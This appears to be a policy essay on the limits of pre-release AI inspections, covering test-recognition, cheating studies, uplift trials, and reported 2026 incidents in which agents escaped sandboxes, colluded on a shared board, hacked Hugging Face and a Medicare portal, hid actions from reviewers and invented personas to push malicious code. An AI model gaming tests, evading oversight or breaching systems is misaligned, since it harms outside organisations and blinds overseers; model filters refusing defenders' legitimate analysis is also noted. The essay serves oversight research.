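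In experiments by Angell and colleagues, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. A twentyfold reduction would turn three billion tests into 150 million, though the reduction could differ for much rarer failures. Each estimate also applies to only one question. Harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so testers still need a good collection of questions. Angell and colleagues could use their estimates to predict the average and worst risk on untested questions, but only for small models whose parameters are public. A government would need white-box access to do this with a frontier model.

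Evidence from inside a system could in principle show why a failure cannot happen, which no amount of sampling can do. For ordinary software, engineers sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 1993 that such a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Such a proof is harder for a language model because nobody has precisely specified what counts as a harmful answer.

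### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who cannot rule out a failure before release can limit how many people use the model while collecting more evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention setting looser safety requirements for some systems when they first enter service. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence alone cannot settle.

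The rule of three shows how much a gradual release can help. If a model has had N uses without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next M uses is at most about 3M/N, with the same 95% confidence as before. In this example, each stage begins only if the previous one was clean:

| Stage | Clean uses beforehand | Uses in this stage | Expected failures, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected customers | 10,000 | 1 million | 300 |
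| Wider preview | 1 million | 100 million | 300 |
| Full release, first day | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 |

Releasing the model to everyone right after the 10,000 tests would allow 300,000 failures on the first day. In a staged release, the developer could also stop after the first few failures, before all 300 occurred. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts during this release to track how close real conversations come to producing a harmful answer and estimate how much longer the release can safely continue.

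This assumes that the developer notices failures. A customer will complain about a deleted file, but someone who gets help with a weapon will not, and the harm may come months later. Early customers must also resemble later ones. The organisations that got Mythos early were using it to defend their systems, so their experience gave little evidence of whether Fable 5's filters would withstand people trying to get around them. Developers could reduce this gap by inviting skilled attackers into each stage and paying them for every bypass they report.

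Staged release works best when each failure does limited damage and the developer can withdraw the model. If a single failure could start an epidemic, even the smallest stage could be too large. An open-weight model has only one stage, because anyone can download it once the weights are published.

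## Does a test show how a model will behave in use?

A failure rate measured in tests applies to ordinary use only if the test conditions are like ordinary use, and running more tests does not make them more alike. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Users may later draw out abilities that the testers did not. The same answer can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Testers also usually have to measure a substitute for the harm, because they cannot let volunteers try to cause a real one, such as an epidemic, to see whether the model helps.

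### Models that recognise a test

Test scenarios often look artificial. For example, a company has no history, a password lies in an obvious place, or a dangerous request seems contrived. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 study by researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use and between chats and agents' work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The study reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell a random test transcript from a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

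Some models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP. Companies' own documents from 2026 show the problem growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

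Anthropic also looks for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated tests, and a second AI model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

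Inspectors can't tell from these rates alone how much to discount a good result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, it will misbehave in 5.7% of all tests, a little over half the true rate. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, a twentieth of the true one. The distortion also depends on which tests the model recognises. A model that recognises only the most tempting scenarios could pass the tests inspectors care about most.

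cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped a choice, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The direction matters because recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened with Astra in the British simulation.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. Models were given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It tested only one added sentence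 in one environment. The 34% may also understate how often Fable 5.2 would take the shortcut in real use, since the model could have recognised some of those runs as tests without being told.

Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's wider benchmark of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flawed scoring. Some of its cheating was also hard to spot. peralice at first thought the grading software had flagged several runs by mistake, because Fable's explanations looked honest, but then found that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code.

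It can therefore be hard to tell whether a better score reflects better behaviour or growing awareness of being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop could reflect real improvement or a better ability to recognise a test. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, although its awareness score was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's (36% and 35%), which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. This is weak evidence, though, because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

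Awareness of being tested can distort measurements of a model's skill as well as its conduct. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may perform below its ability in a test.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to build tests from real work. For its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI forecast misbehaviour using a simulated deployment based on traffic from its own internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Such traffic contains the unfinished files and vague instructions that invented scenarios tend to lack. A government has no such traffic unless a developer shares it, and the developer's customers may object to that.

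Testers can also run each scenario with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. This needs only black-box access. If the model behaves the same both times, its suspicions matter less, and if it doesn't, the difference gives a rough idea of how far to trust the other results. But a model that is already certain it is being tested will not react to the cue, so equal results are reassuring only if the scenario was convincing without it.

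White-box access allows a more direct check. Testers can find the internal activity that accompanies a model's recognition of tests, dampen it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. But dampening that activity may change other things too, so the extra misbehaviour may have another cause. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects black-box tests for deception, and that testers looking for signs of a possible loss of control therefore need deeper access.

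A fully realistic test would be dangerous, because an agent connected to real systems can damage them. The British institute therefore simulated the outside world when it tested Astra. Inspectors can get closer to real conditions after release by using ordinary accounts, as the GAO investigators did, or by studying records of actual use. Anthropic accepts that the 5.2 models' suspicions of being tested make their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In addition to tests, it draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and research on the models' internals.

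### What users can add after an inspection

Inspectors can underestimate what a model is capable of even if it behaves the same way in tests and in use. According to Engadget, UK AISI described its results for OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated network as their minimum capabilities, and said that new kinds of behaviour during the tests led it to believe the models could do more.

Users have more time with a model than its inspectors had, and they keep inventing ways to improve its performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) estimated the gains from improvements made after a model's main training, such as giving it tools, better instructions, software that organises its work, or a way of choosing among several answers. It measured each gain by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training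 to achieve the same result. Most gains matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Where a method needed further training, this usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from particular tasks and older models, so the multiples can't be assumed to hold for a model of 2026, but they show how a cheap addition could take a model past a threshold it had not reached during inspection.

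Extra computing time helps even without a new method, because it allows more attempts. This is useful for attacking software, where an attacker can see at once whether an exploit works and loses little if it fails. It helps much less when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to keep checking their safeguards throughout a model's life, because better tools and new kinds of attack can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model's capabilities have not changed.

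Models such as GPT-4o change too often for inspectors to test every update. Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 had a more practical rule. It called for a full assessment when a new model's performance had improved as much as it normally would with four times the training computation, or when six months of progress in further training and elicitation had accumulated. The time limit is more useful to a government because it covers a model that its developer hasn't changed but that other people have learned to use better.

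Testing on a fixed schedule still misses sudden changes. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and says that the safeguards are just as robust. That is possible if the old filters blocked mostly harmless requests, but a government that had tested only those filters couldn't know whether the new ones were as robust. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests its GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding that the models were less resistant to bypasses than before.

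A short, standard set of tests after each such change would show whether a full inspection was worthwhile. The same tests should be run when an agent gets new tools or permissions, or when an outsider shows that the model can do much more than the official result suggested. If inspectors worry about models that can complete half of a set of attacks, a model that completed 45% needs another look after a small improvement, while one that completed 5% can wait.

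Developers can change a model while it is still being inspected, much as Boeing changed the 737 MAX during its certification. SecureBio received new launch candidates of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November, one week before its final report was due. An inspection report therefore has to identify the exact version and safeguards it covers. This is of limited use for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them without having to tell the inspectors.

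### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that much safety testing wrongly treats safety as a property of the model. Whether an answer does harm, they say, depends mostly on who asks for it, what that person does with it and what defences they meet.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. An attacker can ask a model for a persuasive message to a company's staff without mentioning fraud. The dangerous part is the link or attachment, which the attacker adds later, so the model gets the same request that an honest marketing department might send. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse a great deal of legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong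 mainly outside the model, in this case in email filters and web browsers, and that testers should ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. They would keep adversarial testing, but mainly as an early warning so that defenders know which attacks to expect.

Current products support part of this argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions that, like their predecessors, share one underlying model. An inspector therefore can't say whether "the model" is safe without knowing which version is meant and who will have it. The danger also depends on defences, since the same model is less dangerous to a company that has replaced its old systems. After the British tests, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

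But some capabilities are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model could reliably guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, one user with bad intentions among millions would be enough to start a pandemic. There is no equivalent of an email filter for a spreading virus, and a vaccine takes at least months to develop and distribute. It would make little sense to call such a model safe just because most of its users were harmless. The user's intentions also explain very little when an agent attacks systems that nobody told it to attack.

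The argument holds for some dangers but not others, as a rough calculation shows. The extra harm from a model depends on how many people try to misuse it, how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and how much damage each success does despite all defences. Suppose 1,000 people try, and the model raises their chance of success by one percentage point, so ten more succeed. If defences limit the damage to $10,000 per success, the total is $100,000. If each success can do $10 billion of damage, the total could reach $100 billion. Testing the model mainly helps estimate the increase in the chance of success, which is the same in both cases.

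Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about fraud, and a government would do better to improve defences against it than to judge models on their ability to write a convincing letter. For pathogens, a capability test comes much closer to showing how dangerous a model would be in use. Cyberattacks fall in between, because the danger depends on how quickly vulnerabilities are fixed. The same test result may justify a restriction while hospitals' systems are still vulnerable and be tolerable a year later, once they have been repaired.

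### A laboratory trial with novices

Capabilities are also hardest to measure in biology, because knowing about laboratory work differs from being able to do it. By 2025, models had overtaken specialists in written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields. Many people expected a beginner with such a model to do far better in a laboratory than one without it.

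Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

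The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Nobody told the participants how to do any of this or which materials to choose.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete it with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both groups, so they misjudged both how hard the work was and how much the models would help.

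The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the interval corresponds to between 16 and 173 succeeding with AI.

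Partial results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

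Models that beat virologists on written tests gave beginners little help. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because beginners, unlike experts, can't ask precise questions or notice bad answers. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The beginners may have lacked what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing the work by hand.

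A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failures to the models. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments, which they could do on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right fragments and the right method. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

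Better models can stop recommending the wrong fragment, though they won't quickly improve people's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the models an inspector would see now.

The trial itself only approximated a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. But an attacker might be better trained than the participants and could work for longer than eight weeks.

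### Measuring how much a model helps

Government guidance has begun to distinguish automated tests from studies of people. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports that a draft from early 2026 describes automated tests as less effective for evaluations that involve people. On 24 November, CAISSI published a second draft, on uplift, the extra help people get from a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

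Guidance on uplift has to address the practical problem of trial size. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. An eight-week laboratory trial with 640 people will not fit into a 30-day inspection. Governments could run large trials on models that are already public and use the results to learn which quick tests predict real success. They could also measure progress through the steps of a task, which gives useful information even when hardly anyone finishes.

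Inspectors also have to choose what to compare a new model with. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing a new model with an older one shows inspectors how much a release would add to what people can already use, which a comparison with a control group without AI does not. But if governments use only this comparison, ten successive models could each add a little and all pass.

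### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car regulators once went years without noticing that some cars behaved differently in tests than on the road. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

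Regulators discovered Volkswagen's deception because West Virginia University researchers, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road in 2013. In the results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests in California. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. By then it had sold nearly half a million of the cars in the United States, and a study published that year estimated that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths there.

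The European Union afterwards added measurements on the road to its approval tests. Inspectors would find it harder to do the same for AI models. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, so inspectors may find no incriminating memo and no single piece of code to remove. The researchers in West Virginia also needed only a few cars, a public road and an instrument for a gas that is easy to measure. Outsiders can buy access to a chatbot, but the developer and its customers hold the records of what it does for other users.

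## Can damage come before release, or from models that are never inspected?

An inspection just before release cannot prevent damage a model does earlier. In the spring and summer of 2026, models attacked outside organisations during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Other models never reach an inspector, because their developers keep them in-house, work in another country or publish them without asking permission.

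### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it includes in customers' versions. It had intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer.

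The agents got out and set up a shared message board. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and together the agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

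OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies download. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to such security tests. Nobody has reported a large economic loss, but the agents had taken over parts of a company's network without anyone telling them to.

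Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, where agents had by then gained full control of a research cluster. On 20 July investigators linked this activity to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced the link a day later.

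OpenAI had warnings for weeks, but nobody there judged the problem correctly in time. Agents began leaving each other notes on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw them doing so and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team found that the agents had gained administrator access to the service, then rebuilt it and let testing resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the agents' message board meant.

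ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding answers online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. They already had a way to produce the answers but believed that the software would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

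A test of single agents could easily have missed this behaviour. METR found that agents working together reached some goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Inspectors who test one agent repeatedly learn little about how hundreds of agents will behave once they find each other.

A check at release would not have applied to the main model, a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used and that the company never intended to release. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. Executive Order 14409 ties the government's access period to a release to trusted partners, so the government gets no access period for a model that is never released. OpenAI could have asked for an assessment during development, but it was not required to.

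### Breaches at Anthropic and in Australia

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest break-ins happened in April.

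Anthropic had told the models to break into fictional companies and assured them that they had no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, they did have one. The models therefore took real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, and carried on.
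- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped.

The last of these was the newest model, so newer models may behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

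Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic found all three breaches within two days once it searched specifically for internet access, but the evidence had been in its files for up to three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

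In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. After one public body's website blocked its access to some data, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

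OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian government 29 days later, by email to an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, shows that staff opened the email about 36 hours later and that the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. No one at the agency read about the break-in until 84 days after it happened.

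Faster reporting is possible. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and its strategy chief told a parliamentary committee that this had allowed it to report a later intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Faster reporting limits the damage from a breach but does not prevent it.

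### When an inspection causes the problem

Government inspectors have had a similar accident. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of seven models with live internet access, and in 10 of them agents acted against real people or organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

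Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it appear that the task could not be solved within the rules.

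The inspectors had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what a capable attacker could achieve. Both were common practice, and the institute admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI had publicly linked its own tests to the Hugging Face attack. General security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

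The institute now requires a reason for every internet connection, watches tests as they run and checks that tasks have a legitimate solution. These precautions make tests somewhat less realistic, as in the later simulation that GPT-6 Astra may have recognized as a test. Inspectors will often have to choose between a realistic test that might do damage and a safer one that might mislead them.

A sensible compromise is to remove a model's refusals but keep a monitor that can halt the run. If the monitor halts the run only when an agent leaves the agreed network, it does not distort the measure of how capable the model is. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for customers would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

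### Models that inspectors don't see

Unreleased models can cause damage through internal use as well as through accidents in testing. A company's staff may use a model for months, often with fewer filters than customers get and with access to source code, passwords and large computing clusters. If staff use a model for four months and inspectors see it for the last 30 days, it could do damage for three months before the inspection starts. Cancelling a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't by itself end staff access to the model.

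Agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of what they did, though only on a small scale. An inspector who reads the records later would need copies stored where the agents could not reach them.

A stolen model also bypasses a release check. A model's parameters, or weights, are stored as files. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief can then train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without filters or account controls. Inspectors who test the official product learn little about how dangerous the stolen copy is. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than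 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. After the July attack, OpenAI promised tighter control over access to its weights.

People can get open-weight models without stealing them. The developers of these models may be small firms, or firms in countries that don't take part in a testing scheme. A small developer can also improve someone else's open model cheaply, without the kind of training run that would attract a regulator's attention.

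Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack on the company with leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. If governments had kept such models off the market, Hugging Face would have had a harder time working out what had happened.

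Every AI developer is foreign to most governments. Australia could not have inspected the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal, because the company tested it abroad and did not offer it for sale. Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face. Inspection by the developer's own government protects other countries only if that government inspects well and shares what it learns.

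### What is a delay of four to seven months worth?

Even if inspectors caught a model with dangerous hacking skills and permanently blocked its release, other developers would keep improving theirs. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with similar skills about half a year after the blocked model was ready. Blocking one model would then give defenders more time to prepare, and the benefit would depend on how they used it.

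In a simple model where a fixed share r of the organisations still vulnerable repair their systems each month, a share (1 − r)ᵐ of the original group remains vulnerable after m months.

| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

A delay removes most of the danger before the open model arrives if systems are repaired at a rate of 30% a month, but less than a third of it if the rate is 5%. Holding back a model is therefore much more useful if the government also helps hospitals and local utilities repair their systems in the meantime.

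The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the gap may be wider or narrower in biology. The gap could also change over time. Developers often train models partly on the answers of better ones, so keeping a leading model private might slow those behind it, but a breakthrough in training methods could let them catch up faster. Half a year is rarely enough to prepare for a new pathogen, so a restriction on only one company's model has much less value there unless other governments impose it too.

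### Looking earlier

Inspectors could examine snapshots of models taken at set intervals during training, which would help with dangers that build up gradually. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and forbidden communication both became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the prototype. An inspector comparing snapshots might have seen the trend in May or June.

But OpenAI's own staff already had this access. They lacked the right searches and a rule for responding to alarms. A government team would face billions of records and know the systems less well. Its access would also let more people leak or lose a valuable model. Access during training is therefore most useful if it comes with automatic searches of the records and an advance agreement on which findings would stop a run.

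Evaluators who work inside the company could follow events as they happen. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR's visit to OpenAI that summer suggests the strengths and limits of this arrangement. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, partly to give it more complete data. The team received more than 1,000 full transcripts, far more than outsiders normally see, and formed its own view of why the agents had attacked.

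OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate. It chose the dates and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own response and its plans for repair. It could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every important removal. The transcripts were so long that METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which the team says are often unreliable. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

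METR also acknowledges that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. This worry influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though the staff stand by their conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove most of this pressure, as would a duty to report serious findings to a government office. Without some such link to government, embedded evaluators are there only at the company's invitation, and their work is not government inspection.

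METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack. A permanent evaluator might have seen the alarm of 27 June and argued for stopping the test. If the staff on call had disagreed, the evaluator would have needed the authority to stop the test or someone outside to call.

A third proposal would require a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before a large training run begins. The developer would have to explain how it will contain the model, who will monitor it and what happens if containment fails. Reviewers of OpenAI's plans could have asked why many agents shared one password to an internal service, and whether someone would halt a test after a break-in. They could not have known about the software flaws the agents later discovered. In a good safety case, the developer would therefore show that a second barrier would contain the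 model if the first failed.

The weaknesses of a safety case are that its author wants the run to go ahead and that people under pressure may not follow the plan it describes. Safety cases would work best with someone on site who can compare the document with what the company is actually doing.

### Rules for models that are not for sale

Some governments want binding rules that apply before a model is released. After the Medicare breach, Australia accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review, and companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that a new regulator is to oversee safety controls during development and deployment and carry out independent evaluations, which would be compulsory for open models. The government plans to put these measures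 into law in 2027.

According to Infobae, the official announcement of the plan set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model counts as out of control. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. Australia can enforce that duty fairly easily against companies with Australian customers, but an Australian regulator would find it much harder to supervise a training run in the United States.

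The European Union's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models, but its text can be read either way on whether it covers a model that a company keeps in-house. On the narrow reading it does not, because the duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) also says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

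Supporters of a broader reading can point to the article on models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The Code of Practice likewise calls for its signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, starting before release. The recital's exception also applies only if the model is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. If a company's engineers use an internal model to build a product sold in Europe, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to that product. If an internal agent broke into a database of personal records, it would affect people's rights.

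The two readings lead to similar results for a model on its way to market, because the AI Office can ask after launch how the developer handled risks during development. They differ most for a research model that never goes on sale, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Even on the broad reading, the AI Office would need to show a link to something the company sells in Europe. OpenAI had made other models from that prototype, and selling one of them might have provided that link, but only long after the damage.

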